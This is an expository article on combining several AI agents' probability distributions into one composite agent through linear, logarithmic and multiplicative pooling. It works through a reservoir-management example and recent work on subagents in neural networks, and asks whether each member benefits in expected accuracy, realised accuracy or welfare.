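# Combining many AI agents' beliefs into one composite agent, and whether its members benefit

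## The question and the concepts it needs

Several AI agents, called members, can combine into one composite agent, which holds a single probability distribution and acts on it. The members may be separate systems or tendencies inside one model. Researchers usually call such tendencies subagents. The two questions are how to build the composite's probabilities from its members' probabilities and whether each member is better off for having joined.

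Suppose three AI agents manage a reservoir. Every week they must publish one forecast of the inflow (dry, normal or flood) and take one action, either holding the water or releasing some of it. Agent A schedules the turbines and earns money from stored water. Agent B protects the villages downstream, and Agent C allots water to farms. They run different weather models, and this week their probabilities differ.

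| | Dry | Normal | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Agent C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

One way to form the composite is to average the three rows with equal weights, which gives each outcome a probability of one third. This can be done without knowing the agents' purposes. The average lowers the probability of a flood from one half to one third, and the composite may then decide to hold the water. Agent B could lose from that decision even if the forecast is excellent, so judging whether B benefits requires a measure of how good outcomes are for B.

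Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a survey of rules for merging probabilities, start from a similar case in which three climate experts assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the same event. They say the right rule depends on what the merged opinion is for. A group may want a compromise to act on while each member keeps its own view, or a consensus that every member adopts. It may want probabilities that track the truth, which favours giving competent members more weight, or probabilities that represent the members fairly, which favours equal weights. The question of benefit fits the compromise case best, because members that keep their own probabilities can use them to evaluate the composite. Dietrich and List also mention a single person who must decide whether to go on a hike while their different "selves" disagree about the safety of mountaineering, so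 the idea of members inside one agent is not unique to AI.

### The quantities

The *outcome space* is the finite list of mutually exclusive outcomes to which all members assign probabilities. In the reservoir example, it has three outcomes. A *probability distribution* gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Each row of the table is a distribution. The probability of a broader event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes it includes, which is how Agent A gives 3/4 to "no flood".

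The *expected value* of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose holding the water is worth 100 to Agent A in a dry week, 40 in a normal week and −200 in a flood, and releasing it is worth 0. Under A's probabilities, holding has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ¼ × 40 − ¼ × 200 = 10, so A would hold. Under B's probabilities, the expected value is −65, so an agent with A's payoffs and B's beliefs would release.

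The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the flood comes, Agent B scores ln ½ = −0.69 and Agent A scores ln ¼ = −1.39. Statisticians like this rule because an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probabilities it holds.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

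$$H(P) = -\sum_{o} P(o)\,\ln P(o).$$

The log score an agent expects for itself is the negative of its entropy. Each row of the table has an entropy of 1.04 nats. A forecaster who is certain has an entropy of zero, and one who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third has the maximum entropy, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another:

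$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

The divergence is the log score that a forecaster loses on average by using Q when the outcomes follow P. With B's row as P and A's row as Q, it is 0.17 nats. So if B is right about the weather, A will score −1.21 on average. Of that loss, 1.04 comes from uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face, and 0.17 comes from A's error. The total, 1.21, is the cross-entropy of A's forecast. Swapping P and Q usually changes the divergence, although it does not for these two rows.

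### A belief or a target

A distribution can represent an agent's beliefs or its target, and the numbers alone don't show which. Agent B's ½ is an estimate of how likely a flood is if we read it as a belief, but if we read it as a target, B wants floods in half of all weeks.

The target reading comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts what it will observe and then acts so that the predictions come true. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, who are critics of the idea, illustrate it with a hungry rat at a lever. The rat expects not to be hungry in the future, therefore expects itself to press, and therefore presses. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, who defend the theory, describe the agent's preferences as a target distribution over outcomes and tie it to ordinary utility through the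 softmax function, which exponentiates the utilities and rescales them to sum to one:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}.$$

Solving the formula for the utility of outcome o gives ln P(o), up to a constant. If A's row were a target, a dry week would have a utility of −0.69 and each of the other outcomes −1.39.

This still leaves open what the agent does with its target. A utility maximiser with those numbers would want every week to be dry, while an agent that tries to match the target would want only every other week to be dry. Sajid and colleagues point out this difference but grant that a reward function can always be read as a log-preference, and vice versa. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that the two frameworks converge once utility is weakened to something like log-probability, but that utility in this weak sense can account for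 arbitrary behaviour. Because it fits whatever an agent does, it is a poor guide to what is good for the agent.

The belief and target readings conflict when an agent expects an outcome it wants to avoid. Agent B assigns probability ½ to a flood, and its only job is to keep floods from doing harm. If ln P is used as B's welfare, a flood becomes B's *best* outcome, at −0.69 against −1.39 for a dry or a normal week. A composite that assigns 0.8 to a flood and 0.1 to each of the other outcomes would then raise B's expected welfare from −1.04 to −0.83. This increase makes sense as a measure of forecasting, since B's probabilities would score better in a world with more floods, but it gets B's interests backwards.

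Yon and colleagues give a general reason for keeping beliefs and desires separate. We change our beliefs to fit the world, but we act on our desires to make the world fit them. In active inference, one prediction can play either role depending on its precision, which is the weight it carries against incoming evidence. But the weights are zero-sum, so giving a prediction enough weight to drive action makes it correspondingly less responsive to evidence. Someone reaching for a mug would have to predict that their hand is already at the mug and discount the sight of the hand lying on the table, whereas people in fact watch their hands and correct the reach as they move. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same objection and calls it troubling that a single prediction cannot hold both what one thinks likely and what one wants. Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, in which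 people can feel compelled to take a drug even when they expect no pleasure from it.

Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, disagrees, arguing that active inference does not need the dichotomy because desire is a kind of inference that starts from the agent's general affective state and works down to the precision of particular courses of action. This may well defend the theory as an account of motivation. It gives less support to the idea that an agent's forecast shows what it wants, since desire on this account seems to have its own place and structure.

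Working models in active inference tend to have separate distributions for beliefs and preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the agent has beliefs about where each policy would lead and a preference distribution that someone must usually specify in advance. The agent chooses a policy partly to bring those beliefs into line with its preferences. If Agent B were built this way, it could consistently assign a flood a probability of ½ in its beliefs and 0.05 in its preferences.

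Much of the dispute about composites depends on whether an author treats the members' distributions as targets or as beliefs. If they are targets, a composite that favours the outcomes its members rate as probable gives them more of what they want. If they are beliefs, the same arithmetic shows only that the members would find the composite's world easier to predict.

### Where the question came from

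The older half of the subject comes from statistics. In 1961 M. Stone considered a group that agrees on what the outcomes are worth but disagrees about their probabilities. He proposed that the group act on a weighted average of its members' probability distributions, which he called an "opinion pool". Dietrich and List note that the averaging may go back to Laplace. The distributions in Stone's problem are beliefs, and because all members share one utility function, a merger cannot serve one member's goals at the expense of another's.

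The newer half comes from AI safety. Richard Ngo, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, was looking for a theory of agency that applies at every scale, to a part of a mind as much as to a person, a company or a country. His complaint, in the mentor profile *Richard Ngo*, published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, is that existing frameworks do a poor job of describing agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. (His own sketch of an answer, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of parts that cooperate and compete.)

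In *Hierarchical Agency*, the researcher Jan Kulveit had asked for much the same thing and gave criteria for success. The objects at every level must be of one type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent. The theory must also be able to describe conflict between levels, including cases in which the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Kulveit found active inference attractive because it is an attempt to express everything as one type, roughly "beliefs".

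These demands largely explain the form of the central recent work, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026), which appeared in September 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A weighted geometric average combines several distributions into another distribution, so a composite is also an agent and can itself be a member of a larger composite. A member benefits if its expected welfare is at least as high under the composite's distribution as under its own.

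### Log-probability as utility

That definition requires a welfare function, and Lee and colleagues at first allow any. Each agent has a probability distribution over outcomes and, separately, a number for how much it values each outcome. One of their early constructions uses agents that are each nearly certain of one outcome but prefer another. At this stage the framework can represent Agent B and its dread. They then set welfare equal to the logarithm of the agent's own probability, $W_i(o) = \ln P_i(o)$, and most of their theorems depend on this choice.

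Lee and colleagues choose log-probability as the utility because of how developers train language models. Given some text, a model produces a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next, which is the same as lowering the cross-entropy. If the model gave that token a probability of ½, its score is −0.69, and training pushes the score towards zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network implicitly maximises log-probability, and that the training objective therefore determines the choice of utility.

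The target reading is also more plausible here than in the reservoir example, where no agent controls the rain. A language model's outcomes are its own next tokens, so its distribution over outcomes is also its distribution over actions. If it gives a token probability ½, then under plain sampling it will emit that token half of the time. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that assigns higher probability to outcomes in which it gets food, and so reveals its goal through its predictions. The example works for an agent that can get food, but a hungry agent behind a locked door would expect to stay hungry, so its predictions would not reveal that goal.

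The choice is also mathematically convenient. Taking the weighted average of the members' log-probabilities and applying softmax gives exactly the weighted geometric average of their probabilities, so one operation merges both beliefs and utilities. But the choice also fixes the scale of the utilities. In ordinary decision theory, doubling every utility doesn't change an agent's preferences. Under softmax, doubling the utilities behind A's row changes its probabilities from ½, ¼, ¼ to ⅔, ⅙, ⅙, which makes it a different agent.

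"Dictates" is too strong a word for what training does. Training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare function holds a member's probabilities fixed and scores outcomes by how well they suit those probabilities. Rewarding a network for predicting text accurately does not, on its face, give it a preference for text that is easy to predict. The training objective also scores the whole network, not the individual subagents inside it. After training with cross-entropy, developers also apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lee and colleagues themselves describe as steering a model towards what people prefer.

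The framework also has some internal tension. Lee and colleagues model an agent's actions as samples from its distribution, which is matching behaviour, but expected log-probability is highest when the most probable outcome is certain. An agent with A's row as its target gets −1.04 when left to itself, and would get −0.69 from a composite that made every week dry. By this measure, the agent does better when outcomes follow a distribution other than its own target.

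So treating log-probability as welfare is a modelling choice, which is reasonable for next-token prediction but doubtful for agents that forecast events outside their control. Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline, list finite outcome spaces among its idealisations, and do not claim that its subagents correspond to identifiable circuits or personas in a trained model. Their theorems hold for any members whose welfare is the logarithm of their own probabilities, but a separate argument is needed to show that a given member meets this condition.

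## Ways to pool beliefs

Averaging the rows of the reservoir table is an instance of the linear pool. Its main rival is the logarithmic pool, which averages the members' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities. If the members' distributions are $P_1, \dots, P_n$, and their weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ are non-negative and sum to one, the two rules are

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_{i} \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\log}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} \prod_{i} P_i(o')^{\beta_i}.$$

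The product is a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities. For two equally weighted members, it is the square root of the product of their probabilities. These averages usually sum to less than one over all outcomes, so the rule divides each by their total, Z.

For the first week's three forecasts, both rules give each outcome a probability of one third because the rows are symmetrical. Suppose that a week later only Agents A and B send forecasts, and they disagree more sharply.

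| | Dry | Normal | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Agent B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The square roots of the products are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.64, gives the last row. A normal week is narrowly the least likely outcome in the linear pool, but the most likely in the logarithmic pool, with a higher probability than either agent gave it. An outcome gets a relatively high probability in a linear pool if some member rates it highly, whereas in a logarithmic pool every member must rate it as at least fairly likely.

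### What each pool minimises

Lee and colleagues point out that each pool minimises a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the members' beliefs and the composite's. The direction of the divergence determines which pool results.

Start with the divergence from each member to a candidate composite Q. Expanding the sum gives

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q) = -\sum_i \beta_i H(P_i) - \sum_o P_{\text{lin}}(o)\,\ln Q(o).$$

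Only the last term depends on Q. It is the cross-entropy of Q when outcomes follow the linear pool. This is lowest when Q equals the linear pool, for the same reason that a forecaster maximises its expected log score by reporting its own probabilities.

Now reverse the direction. The definition of the logarithmic pool implies that $\sum_i \beta_i \ln P_i(o) = \ln P_{\log}(o) + \ln Z$, so

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_i) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\log}) - \ln Z.$$

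The right-hand side is smallest when Q equals the logarithmic pool, and the minimum is −ln Z, or 0.45 nats for the two forecasts above.

KL(Pᵢ‖Q) is the log score that member i expects to lose by replacing its forecast with the composite's. KL(Q‖Pᵢ) is the log score that member i's forecast would lose on average, relative to the composite's, if outcomes followed the composite. It becomes very large when the composite gives substantial probability to something the member nearly excludes, which is why the logarithmic pool moves probability away from both dry weeks and floods in the example.

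*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) proposes merging prior distributions from several language models, and cites minimal divergence as a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. But the linear pool also minimises divergence measured in the opposite direction, so the argument needs a reason to choose one direction over the other.

### Adding the logits of several models

Applying softmax to the members' average log-probabilities gives the logarithmic pool, because exponentiating $\sum_i \beta_i \ln P_i(o)$ yields the product $\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$.

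A language model's last layer applies softmax to numbers called logits, one for each token, to get next-token probabilities. Each logit is the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constant cancels in the softmax. So if models share a vocabulary, applying softmax to a weighted average of their logits gives the logarithmic pool of their next-token distributions.

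Lee and colleagues go further and say that any additive decomposition of the logits corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling. They have in mind ensembles, multi-head architectures and products of experts (models that multiply several distributions together). However, a plain sum of logits gives each model an exponent of one, so the exponents sum to the number of models rather than to one. Adding the logits of A and B gives probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which is more concentrated than the logarithmic pool in the table.

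The identity holds again if we change what counts as a member. Doubling A's and B's logits gives more peaked distributions, and if we treat these as the members, their equal-weight logarithmic pool is again 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The composite behaves the same under either description, but its members differ, and a member's welfare depends on which distribution we ascribe to it.

### Picking a member at random

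The linear pool gives the same probabilities as tossing a fair coin to choose Agent A or Agent B, then drawing the outcome from the chosen agent's distribution. The chance of a flood is half of 0.04 plus half of 0.64, or 0.34, as in the table. Lee and colleagues call this a random dictatorship because only one member's beliefs determine each draw.

As a rule for beliefs, the linear pool is exactly right when one member's model is correct and nobody knows which. Each weight is then the probability that the corresponding model is correct, and the pool is the law of total probability. The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* accordingly recommends averaging probabilities when the models rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Its example is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, computed once assuming it comes from transformer-like methods and once assuming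 it comes from emulated beings.

The linear pool also gives an event the same probability however finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the villages care only about whether there is a flood, so the agents merge "dry" and "normal" into "no flood". Agent A now reports 0.96 for no flood and 0.04 for a flood, and Agent B reports 0.36 and 0.64. The linear pool still gives a flood 0.34. The logarithmic pool gives it 0.21, down from 0.25 when the outcomes were separate, even though neither agent's probability of a flood has changed.

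This gives some power to whoever writes the list of outcomes. Dietrich and List note that an agenda setter might change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. The linear pool prevents this because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, a condition Dietrich and List call eventwise independence. With three or more outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy this condition and also adopt any distribution on which all members agree. Dietrich and List credit this result to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981).

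They have doubts about the condition itself, however. It applies to every event built from the outcomes, including artificial ones. If members give different probabilities to snow and to wind, it is hard to see why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, and not on their probabilities for snow and for wind.

Linear pooling can also create correlations that no member believes exist. Suppose one member thinks two pumps will fail independently, each with probability 0.9, and another thinks they will fail independently, each with probability 0.1. The equal-weight linear pool gives each failure a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.41, when independence would require 0.25. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 when applied to the four combinations of working and failed pumps. However, it doesn't preserve every judgement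 of independence when there are more possible outcomes, and Dietrich and List report that no linear, logarithmic or multiplicative pool does unless one member has all the weight.

How bad this is depends on the purpose of the pool. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025), a philosophical survey, cites a result that a group whose pool breaks its members' shared judgements of independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List argue that a pool should preserve only independence that has a causal basis. In the pump example, the new correlation makes sense if one of the two members is right, because the first failure is evidence about which one.

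### Vetoes

Any member with a positive weight can exclude an outcome from a logarithmic pool by giving it probability zero, whatever the others think, because a geometric average is zero if any of its factors is zero. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one such member, the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by restricting the rule to members that give every outcome a positive probability, and Lee and colleagues make the same assumption.

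Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model satisfies the assumption in theory. But a tiny probability has nearly the same effect as zero. If Agent A lowered its probability of a flood from 0.04 to 0.0001 and moved the difference to a dry week, the logarithmic pool would give a flood a probability of 0.016, even though Agent B gives it 0.64. The linear pool would give it 0.32.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the member knows. *Geometric Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2023), a guide to the logarithmic rule, describes two people with the same initial beliefs about two coin tosses. Both give probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. One then sees that the first toss landed heads, and the other sees that the second landed tails, so together they know that the sequence was heads then tails. The logarithmic pool gives that sequence probability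 one because it rules out every sequence that either person has ruled out. The linear pool gives it 1/3 and the other two thirds to sequences that one of them has seen to be false.

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, use results of this kind to defend the logarithmic pool. They show that among people with a common prior, the logarithmic pool can agree with full Bayesian updating on one another's opinions, which the linear pool can do only in trivial cases. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that harmonic pooling, a different average, also gets the coin example right. They add that someone who reports a probability for every possible sequence has already revealed what they saw, because they give zero to the sequences it rules out, so it would be simpler to share the evidence.

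### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose a storm warning arrives after A and B have made the forecasts in the table. Such a warning is four times as likely before a flood as before a dry or normal week. The composite can pool the forecasts and then update on the warning by Bayes' rule, or the members can each update before their forecasts are pooled. With the logarithmic pool, the probability of a flood is 0.57 either way. With the linear pool, it is 0.67 if pooling comes first and 0.51 if updating comes first.

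The property that the logarithmic pool has here is external Bayesianity, which Madansky proposed in 1964. The proof takes one line. After the update, each member's probability for outcome o is proportional to $P_i(o)L(o)$, where L(o) is the probability of the evidence given that outcome. Pooling these gives

$$\prod_i \big[P_i(o)L(o)\big]^{\beta_i} = L(o)^{\sum_i \beta_i} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i} = L(o)\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

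because the weights sum to one, and the right-hand side is what the composite gets by pooling first.

If a pool is not externally Bayesian, someone who controls when the group hears a piece of news can influence what the group believes. Elkin and Pettigrew give a legal example, in which a company's board is liable if its collective probability that a product would cause injury exceeded a threshold. Without external Bayesianity, the verdict may depend on whether the court combines the directors' opinions before or after accounting for their shared evidence.

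The logarithmic pool is not the only rule with this property, although Huang claims it is and credits Genest and colleagues with the proof. Dietrich and List explain that a rule may also let the weights depend on the members' opinions, provided that shared evidence leaves those weights unchanged. Genest, McConway and Schervish described the whole class of rules in 1986. The ordinary logarithmic pool becomes unique only under further conditions, as Genest showed in 1984 for one set of them. Dietrich and List consider these conditions technical and not compelling in their own right.

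Elkin and Pettigrew also question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of racing. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then learn that she won. Daniel now has the better track record, so it seems reasonable to give him more weight in a forecast of today's race, but external Bayesianity forbids this change.

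Updating the linear pool by Bayes' rule changes the weights automatically, because it is equivalent to updating each member and multiplying that member's weight by the probability it had given to the evidence. In the reservoir example, Agent B considered a storm warning much more likely than Agent A did, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and the composite reaches 0.67. The group gets 0.51 instead only if it returns to equal weights after the warning. A linear pool can update coherently over time, but it has to keep track of changing weights as well as the members' probabilities.

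### Evidence that members gathered separately

Suppose two agents start from even odds on whether a sluice gate has jammed. Each runs its own test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the gate is jammed as if it isn't, so each reaches a probability of 0.8. The tests are independent given the state of the gate, so Bayes' rule multiplies the two factors of four, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

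The linear pool gives 0.8, and so does the logarithmic pool, whatever the weights. Both return any distribution on which all members agree. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence, and the average of two pieces of 4-to-1 evidence is still 4 to 1. (The pool has an accuracy guarantee of its own, but that concerns how it scores against its members and not whether it uses all their evidence.)

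Dietrich and List therefore restrict the case for preserving unanimity to members that share all their information. If two agents reach 0.8 from the same data, the composite has no reason to be more confident than they are. If they reached it from different data, the group knows more than either of them. For this situation they recommend the multiplicative pool. When the members have a common prior p, it is

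$$P_{\text{mult}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z'}\cdot\frac{P_1(o)\,P_2(o)\cdots P_n(o)}{p(o)^{\,n-1}},$$

where Z′ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Each member's distribution is the prior times the strength of its private evidence. Multiplying n of them counts the prior n times, so the formula divides out the n − 1 surplus copies.

When the prior odds are even, the correction has no effect, and multiplying the probabilities gives the right odds of 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1. With other priors, the correction changes the answer substantially. If both agents began at 0.1 and rose to 0.8, each saw strong evidence for a jam, and their combined probability should be 0.99. If they began at 0.9 and fell to 0.8, each saw evidence against a jam, and it should be 0.64. Both agents report 0.8 in all three cases, so a composite that sees only their current probabilities cannot tell which answer is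 right.

Dietrich and List prove that the multiplicative pools are the only rules that give the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. This property differs from external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that everyone receives.

The rule depends on the private evidence being independent once we know the outcome. If both agents had read the same instrument, the right answer would be 0.8, but multiplying would count the reading twice and give 0.94. When only a subgroup shares some of the information, Dietrich and List say that neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool is correct and that the group needs a more complicated rule, built up recursively. Plain multiplication is risky for language models that learned from much the same text, because their information overlaps a lot.

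Even a correct pooling formula cannot recover information that the agents' reports leave out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If the order and the delivery are independent and each type is equally likely, each agent gives a 50% probability of a match whatever it has seen. Pooling these reports leaves the full uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the evidence bears on the answer only in combination. One sentence from each agent stating the type it knows would settle the question. In a separate monitoring task with conditionally independent sensors, Chu and Shen could recover the exact joint probability from the agents' reports after correcting for the information the agents shared.

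### Half the data, or data counted twice

Pettigrew and Weisberg show how much evidence the logarithmic pool discards when people report probabilities for hypotheses rather than for raw observations, as is common in science. Two people with the same prior about a coin's bias each toss it 100 times, and one gets 70 heads and the other 30. The logarithmic pool of their distributions is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, but someone using all the data would update on 100 heads in 200. The pool therefore identifies the right bias, but with half the confidence the evidence supports. The linear pool has two separate peaks, near 0.3 and 0.7.

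With 50 members the loss is much greater, because equal weights count each member's data at one fiftieth of its strength. For groups that must use this pool, Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that each member treat every toss it sees as 50 identical tosses before reporting. The composite then has the beliefs that the complete data support. The members' individual reports are far too confident, so this method suits a group that acts only on the pooled result.

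The multiplicative pool uses all the data at once, but it counts earlier data more than once when the same members pool repeatedly. Suppose two people each toss the coin, pool, toss again and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees two tails. Each carries the first pooled opinion into the second round, so the first two tosses count twice. The final opinion therefore matches two heads in six tosses, although they saw one head in four. Equal-weight logarithmic pooling keeps the proportion at one in four, but the sample still looks too small.

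In a later paper, *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) start with a voter who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and reads a columnist who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, and multiplying the odds gives 73%. The voter then consults a third person, who says 20%. If the voter splits the difference each time, the result is 40% when the columnist comes first and 55% when the columnist comes last. Multiplying the odds gives 40% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally that, when revisions spread to a person's other opinions, multiplication is the only standard rule that makes the order irrelevant. So multiplication works well for consulting several independent sources once each, but it is dangerous for agents that keep exchanging opinions.

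### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the natural default for members with the same evidence and competence, whom philosophers call epistemic peers. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. Equal weights give 50%. If the group gives the third a weight of 1/5 because she does not work on polio directly, and the others 2/5 each, the result is 46%. The result of equal weighting depends on how one counts the members, so it is less neutral than it looks, and counting is awkward for subagents that have no obvious boundaries.

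The most unequal weighting gives all the weight to one member. Elkin and Pettigrew defend this for an intelligence agency whose head sees every report while each officer sees only some. If they all began with the same prior, the head's opinion already reflects everything the officers know.

Basing the weights on each member's track record is less arbitrary. In the linear pool, Bayes' rule does this by scaling each member's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. This assumes that one member's model is the true one, and over time it tends to concentrate the weight on a single member. The logarithmic pool has no such built-in rule. Huang defines its weights as the relative expertise or reliability of each agent, but sets both weights to 0.5 in a test that merges two language-model priors about a coin.

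Expertise also varies by topic, which the linear pool cannot easily accommodate. If the pool took the probability of a dry week from Agent A alone and that of a flood from Agent B alone, the two would sum to 1.28. Dietrich and List note that using different weights for different events can thus fail to produce a probability distribution.

Members with different goals may instead bargain over the weights. A member's gain is how much better it does in the composite than alone, and John Nash's 1950 solution would choose the weights that maximise the product of the members' gains. Agent A controls the turbines, so it might obtain a large weight even if its weather model is poor. The composite's probabilities would then partly reflect bargaining power, which makes them a poor guide to the weather. Bargaining also requires a way to measure each member's gain, which none of the pooling formulas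 provides.

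## What it means for a member to benefit

A member can benefit from a composite in at least three senses. The member may expect the composite to forecast better than the member does, the composite may actually forecast better, or the composite may bring about outcomes that the member values more. Even with only two agents forecasting one event, a member can benefit in one sense but not another. Suppose one agent gives an event a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. Their odds are 1.5 and 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is 3.67. The equal-weight logarithmic pool therefore gives the event a probability of 3.67/4.67, or 0.786.

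### Expected accuracy

The first agent, which forecasts 0.6, expects a log score of −0.673 from its own forecast and −0.761 from the pool's, both calculated with its own probabilities. So it expects to lose 0.088 nats if the pool's forecast replaces its own. The agent that forecasts 0.9 expects to lose 0.046 nats.

Any member that disagrees with the composite expects a loss of this kind, because the log score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this to mean that a forecaster who believes Q gets a higher expected score from reporting Q than from any other report. To prove it for the log score, let $P_i$ be the member's distribution and P the composite's, and write $\mathbb{E}_{P_i}$ for an expected value when outcomes follow $P_i$. Since ln x ≤ x − 1,

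$$\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P_i] = \sum_o P_i(o)\ln\frac{P(o)}{P_i(o)} \le \sum_o P_i(o)\left(\frac{P(o)}{P_i(o)} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The two sides are equal only if P and $P_i$ are the same, because ln x = x − 1 only at x = 1. The proof doesn't depend on how the composite arrived at P, so it covers every pooling rule.

Some natural ways of scoring forecasts lack this property. Suppose Agent B, which gives a dry, normal and flood week probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, received as its score the probability it had given to the actual outcome. An honest report would earn 3/8 on average, and a report that a flood is certain would earn ½. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the log score is the only proper rule, up to shifting and rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to what happened. (Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better,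 but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that most later work treats scores as losses, so the signs are often reversed.)

An agent can have good reason to join a pool before it hears the other reports, even though strict propriety means it will never expect a pool whose forecast it already knows to beat its own beliefs at that time. Suppose the two agents that test a sluice gate each use a test that is right 80% of the time. An agent whose test indicates a jam assigns a jam a probability of 0.8 and expects a log score of −0.50 on its own. It thinks there is a 68% chance that the other agent will also report 0.8, which would leave the logarithmic pool at 0.8, and a 32% chance that the other will report 0.2, which would bring the pool down to 0.5. Across both cases, it expects the pool to score −0.43. It would expect −0.37 from a composite that combined the two tests by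 Bayes' rule.

How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on what the member does with its forecasts. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that a pragmatically rational agent measures the expected loss of its beliefs with a strictly proper scoring rule, but that the right rule depends on the decisions it expects to face. Agent A's own first-week forecast gives an expected value of 10 for holding the water and 0 for releasing it. If A adopts the first week's pooled forecast of one third for each outcome, the expected value of holding falls to −20, so A releases the water and gives up 10 by its original beliefs. If A moved only from ½, ¼ and ¼ to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, it would still hold the water and lose nothing. The log score registers a loss in both cases, so it suits an agent that faces many kinds of decision better than one that faces only this one.

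### Realised accuracy

Although every dissenting member expects the logarithmic pool to do worse than its own forecast, the pool is certain to beat the members' average. Taking logarithms of the pooling formula gives, for whichever outcome o occurs,

$$\ln P(o) = \sum_i \beta_i \ln P_i(o) - \ln Z.$$

The left side is the pool's log score and the sum is the weighted average of the members' scores, so the pool's score exceeds that average by −ln Z for every outcome. A geometric average is at most the arithmetic average, so Z is at most $\sum_o \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o) = 1$ and the difference is never negative. It is zero only when all members with positive weight agree.

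For the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, Z is √(0.6 × 0.9) + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.935, so the gain is 0.067 nats. If the event occurs, the members score −0.511 and −0.105, an average of −0.308, and the pool scores −0.241. If it doesn't occur, the members average −1.609 and the pool scores −1.542.

This is consistent with strict propriety because each member expects the other to do badly. The agent at 0.6 expects a score of −0.673 for itself, −0.984 for the agent at 0.9, and −0.761 for the pool. It therefore expects the pool to score worse than it does, but better than the average of the two agents.

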